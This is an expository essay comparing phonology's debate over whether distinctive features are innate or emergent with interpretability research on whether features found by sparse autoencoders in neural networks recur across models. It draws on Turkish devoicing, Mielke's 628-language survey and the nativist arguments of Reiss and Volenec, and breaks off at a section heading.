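# Are the Features Found in Neural Networks Universal or Emergent? The Question Judged Against Phonology's Feature Debates

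## Features in phonology and in neural networks

Phonology is the branch of linguistics that studies how languages organise speech sounds, including which differences distinguish words and how sounds change in different surroundings. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies the internal computations of neural networks. Phonologists explain how sounds behave using properties that several sounds share, such as voicing or nasality, which they call distinctive features. Interpretability researchers also use the word "feature", but for a pattern of activity inside a network that accompanies some recognisable property of the input. They use these patterns to explain the network's behaviour.

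Researchers in each field disagree about where its features come from. Some phonologists hold that every child has the same fixed, innate set. Others hold that features are emergent, meaning that each learner constructs them from the language they hear. Some interpretability researchers expect different networks to arrive at the same features, while others think the features depend on the training data and on the tool that extracts them.

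### Turkish consonants and distinctive features

*The Emergence of Distinctive Features* (Mielke, 2008) introduces the subject with the Turkish word for "book", which is *kitap* on its own but *kitabım* in "my book". The *p* at the end of the bare word corresponds to a *b* before a vowel. Many other nouns behave the same way. *A voicing alternation in the obstruent class* (University of Texas at Austin) lists *kap* "container" beside *kaba* "to the container", *tat* "taste" beside *tada*, and *güç* "power" beside *güce*.

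A phoneme is a sound unit that can by itself distinguish two words. Turkish /p/ and /b/ are separate phonemes because both can occur before the same vowel, as in *sapa* "to the stalk" and *kaba*. The noun *sap* "stalk" also shows which sound is basic in *kitap* "book". If the basic sound were /p/, and a rule turned it into *b* before vowels, "to the stalk" would be *saba*, not *sapa*. So the stem of *kitap* is /kitab/, and a rule turns the *b* into *p* at the end of a syllable.

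Written out sound by sound, the rule is a list: *b* becomes *p*, *d* becomes *t*, *c* (the sound that begins English "jam") becomes *ç* (as in "church"), and *g* becomes *k*. The list leaves out what the four changes have in common, which is that the vocal folds stop vibrating. The University of Texas at Austin analysis puts the whole rule in one line:

[−sonorant, −continuant] → [−voice] at the end of a syllable

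Sonorant sounds, such as vowels, nasals and *l*, let air out without a build-up of pressure. Continuant sounds let air keep flowing through the mouth. Both conditions are necessary. Without [−sonorant], the rule would also devoice *m* and *n*, which block the mouth just as *b* and *d* do. It would also devoice *v* and *z* without [−continuant], but these stay fully voiced at the end of *ev* "house" and *deniz* "sea". Distinctive features are properties like these, which phonology uses to classify sounds and tell them apart.

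Features also make descriptions much shorter. Turkish has eight vowels, which form 28 pairs, so listing each contrast separately would take 28 statements. Mielke recounts how Roman Jakobson, one of the founders of feature theory, reduced the 28 contrasts to three. Each vowel is high or low, front or back, and rounded or unrounded, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, one for each vowel.

A phonologically active class is a set of sounds that undergo or trigger the same sound pattern in a language. A natural class is a set that a given feature theory can pick out by a conjunction of its features, to the exclusion of all other sounds in the language. Phonologists have often equated the two, but Mielke uses Japanese to show that they can differ. In Japanese compounds, a voiceless consonant at the start of the second word may become voiced, so *ama* "nun" and *tera* "temple" give *amadera*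 "nunnery". The consonants *t*, *k*, *s*, *sh* and *h* take part but *p* does not, so *genmai* "whole rice" and *pan* "bread" give *genmaipan*. Those five consonants are an active class, but they are not a natural class in the most influential feature theory, that of Noam Chomsky and Morris Halle's *The Sound Pattern of English* (1968), because no conjunction of its features covers all the voiceless consonants except *p*. Conversely, *b*, *d*, *z*, *n*, *m* and *r* form a natural class in that theory, but no known pattern of Japanese singles them out.

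Phonologists infer distinctive features from sound patterns because they can't observe them directly, and even data as orderly as the Turkish nouns can support more than one inference. In *Fricative patterning in aspirating versus true voice languages*, Nicolae and Nevins (2015) argue that Turkish is not a final-devoicing language. They attribute the alternations to voicing between vowels and strengthening of final consonants.

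### Activations, directions and superposition

A neural network processes an input in layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, with one number for each neuron. A layer with 768 neurons therefore represents every input as a point in a 768-dimensional space.

Interpreting a network one neuron at a time often fails because many neurons respond strongly to several things that look unrelated to a human observer, which researchers call polysemanticity. Researchers therefore study directions in the activation space instead. A direction is a fixed set of proportions across all the neurons, such as "three parts of the first neuron to four parts of the second". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, describes the linear representation hypothesis, under which a concept corresponds to one such direction. How far the activations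 extend along the direction measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding the direction to the activations shifts the network's behaviour accordingly. The survey treats the hypothesis as a useful approximation with known counterexamples.

The usual explanation for why a network spreads its concepts over directions, instead of giving each one a neuron, is superposition, the hypothesis that a layer encodes many more features than it has dimensions. A space of 768 dimensions can hold only 768 directions at right angles to each other, but it can hold far more at nearly right angles. If only a few of them are active at a time, the interference between them stays small. Each neuron then contributes to many directions, which would account for polysemanticity. On this view, the purpose of a dictionary is to recover the many directions from the smaller number of neurons.

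Superposition has not been established in large language models. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own, and that dictionary methods can return interpretable features even where there is no superposition. The second point means that a long, readable dictionary does not by itself show that the network uses the entries.

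### How a sparse autoencoder builds a dictionary

The standard tool for making such dictionaries is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE: a small network trained to rebuild another network's activations from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, give the usual formulas. In slightly simplified notation, with *h* for the activations, an encoder first computes the strength *z* of every dictionary entry:

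z = ReLU(E h + e)

E is a table of learned weights, e is a list of learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number by zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activations:

ĥ = D z + d

Each column of D is the direction that belongs to one entry, and d is another list of offsets. One entry, with its direction and the strength with which each input activates it, is a dictionary feature. Training adjusts E, e, D and d to make the following loss as small as possible over many inputs:

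loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active entries. The analyst chooses λ, the weight of the penalty, and m, the number of entries.

An invented speech network with two neurons shows what the loss does. Suppose the first neuron has activation 3 for any voiced sound, the second has activation 4 for any labial sound (one made by closing the lips), and both are otherwise at 0. Then *d* gives (3, 0), *p* gives (0, 4), and *b*, which is both voiced and labial, gives (3, 4).

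Take a dictionary with two entries, a voicing direction (1, 0) and a lip direction (0, 1). For *b* the encoder computes strengths of 3 and 4, and the decoder returns 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1) = (3, 4). The reconstruction is exact. With λ = 0.1 the penalty is 0.1 × 7, so the loss is 0.7. (Training would in fact settle on strengths of 2.95 and 3.95. That adds 0.005 of reconstruction error and takes 0.01 off the penalty, which is one reason why real SAE reconstructions are only approximate.)

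Adding a third entry lowers the loss on *b* from 0.7 to 0.5 and keeps the reconstruction exact for all three sounds. The new entry has the direction (0.6, 0.8), which points at *b* because 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). Encoder weights of 5/3 and 5/4 with an offset of −5 give it a strength of 5 on *b* and 0 on *d* and *p*. Weights of (1, −1) for the voicing entry and (−4/3, 1) for the lip entry give both a strength of 0 on *b* and leave their strengths on *d* and *p* unchanged.

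The small dictionary contains two distinctive features. The larger one has a better score, but it gives *b* its own entry, and its voicing entry is inactive for *b* even though *b* is voiced. The network is the same in both cases. The dictionaries differ because one diagonal step of length 5 is shorter than two perpendicular steps of 3 and 4 combined. Wherever there is room for another entry, the penalty therefore favours an entry for a common combination over separate entries for its parts. This network has no superposition either, although the larger dictionary has more entries than the layer has neurons.

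Real dictionaries are far larger. Aparin and colleagues apply SAEs to Whisper, a widely used speech recognition model. Their dictionaries have 6,144 entries for a 768-neuron layer in the small version of Whisper and 10,240 entries for a 1,280-neuron layer in the large one. The SAEs enforce sparsity directly by limiting the active entries to 50 at each position in the recording, less than one per cent of the dictionary.

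In the blog post *Distinctive features in phonology and "polysemanticity" in neural networks*, Benzon (2023) compared the 14 distinctive features that serve for the 38 to 49 phonemes of English to a network's neurons, and the phonemes to the network's features, which far outnumber its neurons. The example of *b* shows that this pairing is plausible, although the shared word "feature" suggests the reverse.

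### What interpretability researchers mean by "feature"

The word "feature" has no settled meaning in research on neural networks. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that it is applied to individual neurons, linear directions and the components of circuits (subnetworks responsible for a particular behaviour), and attributes the ambiguity to "genuine disagreement about the right level of analysis". Barez and colleagues define a feature broadly, as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts a concept and causally affects the network's behaviour with respect to that concept. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) uses the narrow technical sense, a unit in the wide layer of an SAE, and leaves open how such units relate to human concepts. A unit can easily be a feature in the narrow sense but not in the broad one. The entry for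 *b* above reconstructs the activations perfectly, but that alone is no evidence that any later layer processes *b* as a unit.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes another confusion. Researchers use "feature" both for something inside the network, such as a direction, and for the property of the input that it represents, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the internal item the vehicle and the property its content. This distinction matters for any claim that two networks have "the same feature", because both may represent that a text is in French while one uses a single direction as the vehicle and the other uses several. Williams and colleagues also doubt that a network has one true decomposition. In their view, different ways of dividing it up can suit different purposes, much as a biologist may study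 cells or whole organs.

### Whether a feature recurs and why

A feature can be both universal and emergent, because "universal" describes whether the same feature recurs across different languages, networks or dictionaries, while "emergent" describes how it originates. Every learner might build the feature afresh from data and still end up with the same one.

Recurrence is stronger evidence of a common source when the recurring thing was unlikely to arise independently. Mielke illustrates this with restaurant names. Most large North American cities have an Ethiopian restaurant called Blue Nile, and these restaurants have similar menus and music. No company connects them. Their owners chose the name independently because the river rises in Ethiopia and customers have heard of the Nile. Inferring a company from many coffee shops called Starbucks would be sound, because hardly anyone would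 think of that name for a coffee shop unprompted. Phonologists have taken the occurrence of final devoicing in many unrelated languages as evidence that [voice] is innate. The strength of that argument depends on how unlikely [voice] was to arise repeatedly without being innate.

Recurrence has at least three possible causes, and they can act together.

Phonologists in the tradition of Chomsky and Halle place distinctive features in the learner's built-in makeup, as part of Universal Grammar, the inborn capacity for language that all humans are supposed to share. The counterpart in a neural network is its architecture, meaning the arrangement of its layers and the operations they perform, together with the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts its weights during training. Architecture can favour some features over others. Barez and colleagues note that some layers apply an operation like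 ReLU to each neuron separately, which makes individual neurons meaningful units in those layers. In other parts of the network, no operation acts on neurons individually, and a feature may lie along any direction.

Learners may also agree because they learn from the same world. Speakers of all spoken languages have similar mouths and ears, and Jakobson's early work based the universality of features on this similarity. The vocal tract is also part of the human endowment, but on this account it acts through the speech that learners hear and produce, without any list of features in the mind. Networks trained on large collections of text also learn from the same languages and facts, whatever their architecture.

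The third cause is the analyst's method. A linguist who describes every language with the features of *The Sound Pattern of English* will find those features in every language. Mielke complains that phonologists adjust feature systems slightly to fit each difficult case, and that the standard systems appear to cover more than they do because nobody considers all the adjustments together. The SAE is the corresponding method in interpretability. Two SAE dictionaries may share an entry because the same sparsity penalty divided the activations in the same way, as it would in any two networks with the voicing and lip neurons of the example.

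Telling these causes apart requires varying one while holding the others fixed, which is much easier with neural networks than with languages. A researcher can train the same architecture on different data, train a different architecture on the same data, or retrain only the SAE from a new seed, the number that fixes its random starting values. Changing the seed alone is enough to replace some of the SAE's entries. The researcher can also delete a direction and see how the output changes. Phonologists cannot rerun the history of Turkish or raise a child on invented speech. Even in his survey of 628 language varieties, Mielke could only compare existing languages.

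Phonology starts from better evidence. A phonologist posits [voice] because a group of sounds behaves alike in Turkish, so every feature has a role in the grammar from the start. An SAE finds its entries in activations alone, by a criterion that ignores how the network later uses them, so their role has to be tested afterwards. The features also differ in form. Distinctive features are few and usually have two values, and the negative value can matter as much as the positive one. The Turkish rule, for example, applies to sounds that are *not* sonorant and *not* continuant. Dictionary features number in the thousands and have graded strengths, which are never negative when the SAE uses ReLU. A dictionary can record that a sound is not sonorant only by giving non-sonorants their own entry or by leaving the sonorant entry at zero, along with thousands of others.

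## The case that phonological features are innate

The claim that all languages draw on one short list of features is older than the claim that the list is innate. Jakobson, Fant and Halle introduced their list in *Preliminaries to Speech Analysis* (1952) with a common listening test, in which an announcer reads out isolated English words, such as *bill*, *put* and *fig*, and a listener has to identify each one from its sound alone. *Bill* differs from *pill* by one minimal distinction, the same one that separates *dill* from *till*. It differs from *till* by two and from *sill* by three. To recognise the *b*, the listener makes a series of two-way choices. Choosing non-nasal over nasal, for example, rules out *mill*. Jakobson and colleagues called each choice a distinctive feature and each bundle of simultaneous choices a phoneme.

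Jakobson and colleagues found twelve oppositions in the languages of the world. Voiced/unvoiced separates *b* from *p*, nasal/oral separates *m* from *b*, and interrupted/continuant separates stops from sounds like *s*. Many of the names describe how a sound seems to a listener. Low frequencies predominate in grave sounds and high ones in acute sounds, so the grave/acute opposition separates both *p* from *t* and back vowels from front vowels. They called the list a provisional sketch and added that no language uses all twelve.

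Jakobson and colleagues' list of features stayed short partly because they counted some different articulations as one feature. Some languages of the Caucasus have consonants made with rounded lips, and Arabic has consonants made with a narrowed throat. Both movements lower the consonant's resonances, and they held that no language uses both, so they treated the two as variants of one opposition, flat/plain. They had some independent support, since speakers of Bantu languages and Uzbek replace the Arabic consonants with rounded ones. Even so, "flat" recurs in Arabic and in the Caucasus partly because of that choice.

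### How the features entered Universal Grammar

Chomsky and Halle's *The Sound Pattern of English* (1968) shifted the emphasis to the movements of the speech organs. *Phonological Markedness and Distinctive Features* links this change to a wider shift in interest from the perception of language to its production. *Radical substance-free phonology and feature learning* (Odden 2022) counts at least 26 features in the book's system. The old opposition between grave and acute became two features, [back] for vowels and [coronal] for consonants made with the front of the tongue. A theory of the 1990s merged them again. Phonologists who believe in a universal list of features have never agreed on its contents.

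Chomsky and Halle also emphasised that features are innate and therefore universal, whereas Jakobson and colleagues had described the languages of the world (Rialland, Ridouane and van der Hulst 2015, *Features in Phonology and Phonetics*). The term "Universal Grammar" made this change easy to miss. In 1968 Chomsky and Halle defined it as a system of conditions that characterise any human language, but by 1980 Chomsky was using it for the state of the child before any experience of language. A feature that every child builds from speech could meet the first definition but not the second. Phonologists nevertheless treated innateness as settled for decades, and nobody tested it systematically before Mielke did.

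More recently, Dresher (2014), in *Universal Feature Theory Without Universal Features*, reports a growing consensus that features are not innate. Reiss and Volenec (2022), in *Conquer primal fear*, defend the older view that they are, against what they call an unjustified empiricist bias. Their sense of "innate" includes traits that appear after birth, such as teeth and puberty. The usual philosophical sense is similar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and Language* contrasts innate traits with those shaped by interaction with the perceived environment.

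### Fodor's argument about primitives

Reiss and Volenec start from an argument by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Fodor holds that people learn by forming hypotheses and testing them against experience, and that they can form hypotheses only from concepts they already have. A learner can build some concepts by combining simpler ones, but primitive concepts have no parts, so they can't be acquired this way and must be innate. Reiss and Volenec add the premise that distinctive features are primitives, and conclude that features are innate.

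To learn the Turkish devoicing rule, for example, a child must form a hypothesis such as "stops lose their voicing at the end of a syllable". A child with no concept of voicing could not form it, no matter how many nouns they heard.

The case depends mostly on the added premise. Fodor's argument, if sound, establishes that learners start with some primitives, but not whether [voice] is one of them or a combination of simpler ones. His account permits learning by combination, so a child might assemble [voice] from auditory dimensions such as pitch and duration, using a general ability to group similar things. Reiss and Volenec object that true blank slates never learn. They cite a 2017 paper on a Go-playing program that used the phrase "tabula rasa" although engineers had built in a great deal of learning machinery. The example is correct, but it supports only the weaker conclusion that learners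 start with something built in. The engineers supplied the rules of the game and a way of learning, but no list of strategic concepts. Networks trained on speech recordings allow a more direct test of the same point.

Reiss and Volenec have a better argument, based on how many ways a child could group sounds. For example, if a child's mother speaks French and Italian, her speech also carries information about who she is and whether she is happy, and voiceprint software can recognise her in either language. The child must ignore this information and find the properties that matter to French and Italian. With so many possible groupings, it is surprising that languages have such similar categories and that phonologists have never needed more than about thirty features. A small innate set of features would explain both.

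Another shared bias could also explain them. The speaker's identity never distinguishes one French word from another, so a child who attended only to differences that go with a difference in meaning would learn to ignore it. Reiss and Volenec accept that learners may use meaning this way to decide which distinctions to keep, but they reply that a learner has to represent a difference before discovering that it matters.

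### The card game

Mark Hale and Charles Reiss had made the same point in *The Phonological Enterprise* (2008) with an analogy that Odden retells. Playing cards stand for utterances, and an innate "card grammar" supplies the only properties a learner can use to represent them. Suppose these properties are the four suits and "number card". The learner represents the three and the six of diamonds identically, as "number card, diamonds", and the king of diamonds simply as "diamonds". The pack is reduced to eight representations. However much the learner plays, it can't discover that the three differs from the six, because it has no way to record the difference. Another card grammar, with individual numbers and colour, separates the two of hearts from the three of hearts but not from the two of diamonds.

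Hale and Reiss conclude that children must have access from the start to every feature that any language uses. A child who could represent only the vowels *i*, *a* and *u* would never find out that the surrounding language had seven vowels. The child therefore begins by representing all possible contrasts and then drops those the language does not use.

Odden objects that the analogy leaves out the stages between the ear and the phonology. In his version of the game, the learner sees jacks of clubs that differ slightly in appearance. An early stage of processing registers the difference, but the learner at first maps them to the same card in the grammar. When the learner later notices that the rules treat them differently, the mapping can be corrected because the early stage still holds the difference. Odden compares this to a child learning German who first stores the word for "federal"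 as /bunt/, as it sounds, and changes it to /bund/ after working out that German devoices final consonants. On his account, the general notion of a feature and the possible forms of a rule are innate, but the particular features are learned because the rules of the language require them.

Reiss and Volenec answer that Odden's cards already have a discrete "J" and a discrete club on them. These symbols are the primitives, and Odden has not explained where they come from. In their view, a learner can discard distinctions only from representations that already consist of linguistic features.

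Reiss and Volenec are right that Odden needs an earlier stage that registers the differences, but ordinary hearing may be enough for that. They cite the finding that people can discriminate more than 1,000 levels on a single pitch scale, far more than the number of vowel heights in any language. A child with such hearing is in a much better position than a card player who cannot tell a three from a six. The harder problem is how the child divides a finely graded signal into a few discrete categories. The card game doesn't help explain this, because cards are already discrete.

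### What twenty features can express

Critics of innate features also object that the list would have to be implausibly long. Elizabeth Cowper and Daniel Currie Hall (2014), for example, wrote that learners would need a very large set of possible features to choose from. Reiss and Volenec reply with arithmetic. If every segment (an individual speech sound) has a plus or a minus for each of 20 features, the number of possible segments is

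2²⁰ = 1,048,576.

If a segment may also lack a value for some features, which phonologists call underspecification, each feature has three options, and the number becomes

3²⁰ = 3,486,784,401.

A language's inventory is a selection from these segments. Even without underspecification, there are 2 to the power of 1,048,576 possible inventories. That number has more than 315,000 digits, while estimates of the number of particles in the universe have about 86.

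The same holds on a smaller scale. Five common vowel features with three options each give 3⁵ = 243 vowels, or 216 without those that are both high and low. Reiss and Volenec divide these among five regions of the vowel space and discard about half to keep vowels from neighbouring regions apart, which leaves about 20 in each region. The textbook "five-vowel system" could then be any of 20⁵ = 3.2 million systems.

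Twenty features can express far more inventories than languages could ever use, which answers the objection about length. But the same calculation holds for any twenty independent two-valued features, including learned ones and ones nobody has proposed, so it gives no reason to prefer one set to another.

The choice of features matters a great deal when phonologists study classes of sounds instead of inventories. Three features distinguish the eight Turkish vowels. For each feature, a rule can require a plus, require a minus or ignore it, so conjunctions of the three features pick out 3³ = 27 natural classes, out of the 255 groups that eight vowels can form. Another three features could also distinguish the eight vowels but pick out some different classes. Phonologists can decide between the two sets only by looking at how sounds behave in real languages.

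### Symbols without phonetic content

Reiss and Volenec describe features as substance-free, meaning that they are symbols in the brain with no acoustic or articulatory content. They compare a feature to a scout honeybee's record of where food is, which the bee later conveys to the hive by waggling at a particular angle. The record refers to the food's direction relative to the sun, but neither the sun nor the waggling is part of it. Volenec's *The Neurobiological Reality of Phonological Features* likewise describes the feature [nasal] as a neural circuit that refers to the flow of air through the nose.

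Phonological rules manipulate these symbols without regard to what they refer to. Deleting [+round] before [−high] is the same operation as deleting [−high] before [+round]. A separate process, transduction, turns the features into muscle commands. For [+round], it activates at least four facial muscles, with a slightly different setting for *o* than for *u* because the two vowels differ in height. Reiss and Volenec hold that transduction is also innate and works identically in all speakers, so [+round] cannot come out as a lowering of the soft palate. Scheer (2026), in *Phonetics in phonology*, also keeps phonetics out of the phonology, but connects the two with a look-up table that the speaker consults after the rules have applied.

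If features are substance-free, the recurrence of a sound pattern is weaker evidence about Universal Grammar. Reiss and Volenec accept that Universal Grammar would allow a language to voice its consonants at the end of a syllable, the reverse of Turkish, which devoices them. They regard such a system as phonetically unlikely but not ungrammatical. Final devoicing must then be common because of how people produce and hear speech. An innate [voice] feature would explain only why either kind of rule can refer to voicing.

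In this theory, innateness also makes a feature the same feature in different languages. In languages with vowel harmony, the vowels of a word must agree in some property, such as the position of the tongue root, [ATR]. Reiss and Volenec argue that without an innate [ATR], [ATR] harmony in Yoruba and in Québec French would involve two unrelated categories, and much of the literature on harmony would have no common subject. That consequence would be unwelcome, but it is not evidence that [ATR] is innate. Linguists could still compare the two languages by tongue position and its acoustic effects, though Reiss and Volenec cannot define sameness that way because their features have no phonetic content.

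### Evidence from brains, infants and animals

Reiss and Volenec cite several brain studies to show that features are real. Mesgarani and colleagues (2014) recorded from electrodes on the superior temporal gyrus, a brain region that processes sound. One electrode responded selectively to stops, another to sibilants such as *s*, and others to low back vowels, to nasals, and to high front vowels together with the *y* sound of "yes". Phillips and colleagues (2000) played listeners a repeated sound with occasional different ones and measured the brain's magnetic response. They concluded that the left auditory cortex has access to all-or-nothing categories, in which every instance of /d/ counts as the same. Okada and colleagues (2018) scanned people silently reading words whose first consonants shared more or fewer features, and found effects of this overlap.

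These results support the view that the brain groups speech sounds roughly as phonologists do. They do not directly show whether features are innate, because the participants had already learned a language, and learned categories would also be represented in the brain. The responses also match single features only loosely. "High front vowel" is a combination of features, so an electrode that responds to such vowels is more like the dictionary entry for *b* in the invented speech network than like [voice]. Okada's experiment does not prove that features lack acoustic content, since silent readers may imagine the sound of the words. Reiss and Volenec also place Bouchard and colleagues' (2013) map of lip and tongue features in the superior temporal gyrus, but that paper's title refers to the sensorimotor cortex, which controls movement.

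For evidence from infants, they cite only a 1995 survey by the psychologist Janet Werker, in a footnote arguing against the idea that innate features mature only some time after birth. In Werker's best-known experiments, with Richard Tees, infants learned to turn their heads when a repeated syllable changed. At six to eight months, infants from English-speaking homes could distinguish Hindi consonants that English-speaking adults find hard to tell apart, but by ten to twelve months most of the infants could not.

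Hale and Reiss predict this course of development, in which contrasts are present early and lost later. Odden's account fits it equally well, since it requires only that infants can hear the contrasts before their phonology uses them. An infant can hear that two consonants differ without representing the difference as a feature that also applies to other consonants. Even newborns have some experience of speech, because, as Odden notes, exposure to language begins around the thirtieth week of pregnancy.

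Other species share some of the perceptual categories that correspond to features, and opponents of innate features have cited this as evidence against innateness. Reiss and Volenec reply that human phonology uses only a small subset of the available auditory categories, and that evolution may have encoded this subset in the genome.

Nativists' clearest examples of innate knowledge come from animals. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different length and complexity, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. Such cases make innate features more plausible in general, but a comparable experiment couldn't settle whether phonological features are innate. A child who grows up in a foreign community learns that community's sounds, as both nativists and their opponents expect.

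### Irregular classes and the appeal to history

Mielke's main evidence against innate features is the large number of phonologically active classes that no standard feature theory can pick out. Reiss and Volenec respond that Mielke has no theory of what counts as a phonological rule, so nobody can tell whether these classes belong to real rules. They also doubt that a learner without features could detect the patterns, which is the same argument as the card game.

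Their remaining objection is that interactions between rules can obscure a natural class. Suppose a language voices *p*, *t*, *k*, *f* and *s* between vowels, but an earlier rule deletes *t* in that position. A linguist will observe voicing only in *p*, *k*, *f* and *s*, and no conjunction of Chomsky and Halle's features covers these four without *t*, even though the voicing rule applies to a natural class. This is a real possibility, but linguists have to show it for each language by finding the other rule.

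Some irregular classes may instead result from historical sound changes. George N. Clements, a leading feature theorist, held that features are innate and specific to humans. As Rialland and colleagues summarise his view, a feature system should account for the *common* phonological patterns found across languages. By that standard, a nativist can explain the irregular ones historically. The Japanese voicing pattern, which includes *h* but not *p*, is a good candidate. Modern *h* comes from an older *p*, and many words that now begin with *p*, such as *pan* "bread", are later borrowings. The class was regular when the pattern arose, and later changes made it irregular.

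But Japanese children still learn the pattern in its present form, so their grammars must represent it somehow. Regular patterns also have histories. If a series of sound changes can produce an irregular class without innate features, other sound changes may have produced the regular classes in the same way. A nativist who explains the irregular classes by their history therefore needs a further reason to attribute the regular ones to Universal Grammar.

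## The case that phonological features emerge from each language

The owners of the Ethiopian restaurants called Blue Nile chose the name independently, without a parent company, because their circumstances were the same. Mielke adds that these circumstances also explain details that a parent company would not. About 7 per cent of the Ethiopian restaurants in North America are called Blue Nile. Eritrean restaurants serve much the same food, but none has the name, because the river does not flow through Eritrea. The name that Ethiopian and Eritrean restaurants most often share is Red Sea. Ethiopia lost its Red Sea coast when Eritrea became independent in the 1990s, and the Ethiopian owners may have chosen the name before then.

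Nativists usually attribute regular classes of sounds to innate features and irregular ones to historical accident. Mielke argues that both come from history, as do the sound patterns that unrelated languages share. In this account, the origin of a regular class is still visible, while later events have hidden the origin of an irregular one.

This theory keeps features, but the sound patterns come first, and a language has only the features that its own patterns require.

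### From phonetic tendency to feature

Many sound patterns begin as side effects of speaking. For example, speakers tend to lower the soft palate before they finish a vowel that precedes *n* or *m*, which makes the end of the vowel slightly nasal. If listeners hear the nasality as a deliberate part of the vowel, they will reproduce it, and it will become a rule of the language. The rule will apply to all vowels, and only nasal consonants will trigger it, because those sounds were involved in the side effect. A linguist can describe the result with the features [vocalic] and [nasal], but the features did not cause it.

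A pattern can also start with one sound and spread to similar ones. Mielke cites an experiment by Nielsen (2006), who played people recordings of words in which *p* was followed by an unusually strong puff of air. The listeners then pronounced both *p* and *k* with a stronger puff, although they hadn't heard *k* pronounced that way in the recordings.

The Swiss German dialects around Schaffhausen appear to have extended one sound change in different ways. They all pronounce *o* with a lower tongue before *r*, probably the change's original context. In the city, speakers also lower *o* before nasals, which are sonorants like *r*. In seventeen nearby villages, they also lower it before consonants such as *t*, *d* and *s*, which, like *r*, are made with the front of the tongue. Thirteen other villages have both extensions, and in another five *o* lowers before *r* and every obstruent (a stop,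 fricative or affricate) except *b*. No conjunction of standard features picks out the set of consonants in either of these last two groups of villages. Their speakers seem to have learned whatever set their neighbours used, whether or not it was a natural class.

Speakers can extend a sound pattern because of a similarity that is unrelated to the pattern's original cause. Voiced stops slightly lower the pitch of the following vowel, and in Zina Kotoko, a tone language, this effect has become a rule that turns certain mid tones into low tones after voiced consonants. The rule also applies after implosives, which are voiced consonants made by lowering the larynx, even though implosives raise pitch. Speakers apparently extended the rule to implosives because they are voiced.

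### Vowel rounding in Tulu

Mielke applies the theory in most detail to Tulu, a Dravidian language of southern India. A high unrounded vowel in Tulu, written ɨ, becomes *u* when the preceding syllable contains a labial consonant or a rounded vowel. The accusative ending is therefore -ɨ in *arinɨ* "rice" and -*u* in *uurunu* "country village". *Kappu* "blackness" has *u* because of its *p*, but *pudarɨ* "name" keeps ɨ because its *p* and *u* are two syllables back.

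The features of *The Sound Pattern of English* make the two triggers look unrelated. Labial consonants are [+anterior, −coronal] and rounded vowels are [+round], so the rule has to list two classes. Unified Feature Theory, which Clements and Elizabeth Hume developed in the 1990s, gives consonants and vowels the same features for place of articulation. Both triggers are then [labial], and the rule needs only to spread that feature to the following vowel.

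Mielke proposes a history that explains the connection without an innate [labial]. At first, speakers finished moving their lips before ɨ began. Later, they let the movement run on into the vowel, rounding it slightly, and this pronunciation spread through the community for social reasons. Listeners then took the rounded ɨ for *u*, which Tulu already had. Rounding would have affected *i* too, producing a vowel like the one in French *tu*, but Tulu lacks that vowel, so listeners had no category to assign it to. Finally, children learned the rule that the vowel is *u* after these syllables.

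Other histories would have led to the same rule. The rounding might first have affected only vowels directly after a labial sound, or only those after rounded vowels, and later been extended by speakers. Mielke does not claim to know which happened. The words a child hears today are the same in each case, and the child can learn the rule from them without knowing its history. If the change had left out *o*, the triggers would be a slightly odder set, and children would have learned that set instead.

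The Tulu rule is compatible with both theories, because an innate [labial] accounts for it at least as neatly as an emergent feature does. The rule shows only that a phonetically sensible class can arise without an innate feature. To distinguish the theories, Mielke had to look at classes that the proposed innate features do not predict.

### A survey of 628 language varieties

Phonologists had usually defended their feature systems with examples from a handful of languages, and patterns that were hard to analyse tended not to reach the theoretical literature. Mielke therefore collected data from descriptive grammars. He used those written in English on the shelves of two American university libraries, without looking for particular languages. They covered 628 varieties of 549 languages, nearly 8 per cent of the world's total, from 51 families. Well-studied families such as Indo-European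 are over-represented, which should favour the innate theories, whose authors relied heavily on those families.

Mielke extracted from each grammar every set of two or more sounds that undergoes or triggers an alternation, excluding sets that make up the whole inventory. He counted each set once per language, which gave 6,077 phonologically active classes. He then assigned feature values to all 1,040 different sounds in the data and checked whether each class is a natural class in three theories: the one in Jakobson and colleagues' *Preliminaries to Speech Analysis*, the one in *The Sound Pattern of English*, and Unified Feature Theory.

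| Feature theory | Classes it can describe | Share of 6,077 |
|---|---|---|
| *Preliminaries to Speech Analysis* | 3,640 | 59.90% |
| *The Sound Pattern of English* | 4,313 | 70.97% |
| Unified Feature Theory | 3,872 | 63.72% |
| At least one of the three | 4,579 | 75.35% |
| None of the three | 1,498 | 24.65% |

The three theories describe far more of these classes than of random sets of sounds, so their features capture something real about how sounds behave. But even the most successful theory misses more than a quarter of the classes. Unified Feature Theory has the longest list of features and still comes second, mainly because its place features have only one value. Its features can define the class of consonants made with the front of the tongue, but not the class of all other consonants.

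Nativists can reply that many of the missed classes are really two natural classes that happen to undergo the same change. *The Sound Pattern of English* can describe another 1,248 classes, a fifth of the total, as unions of two natural classes. If such unions were coincidences, the most common ones should consist of classes that are very common on their own, but Mielke found that they do not. In the *Preliminaries* system, the most frequent union is [consonantal, oral] or [non-vocalic], which occurs 40 times and means "consonants". Its parts are not common enough to have coincided so often, so the union makes up for a feature that the theory lacks.

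The survey depends on the grammars' descriptions of sound patterns. As Reiss and Volenec objected, an unnoticed second rule can make a natural class look irregular, and nobody knows how many of the 1,498 classes this affects. Removing the affected classes would raise the theories' scores, but it would not explain why some irregular classes recur in unrelated languages.

In *A Theory of Phonological Features* (2016), San Duanmu defends a small universal set of features using a different kind of evidence, large databases of sound inventories, including Mielke's. He concludes that a few two-valued features can distinguish all the sounds that contrast in any language. This test is easier to pass than one based on classes of sounds, because features that distinguish every sound may still pick out the wrong classes.

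### Classes that no feature theory describes

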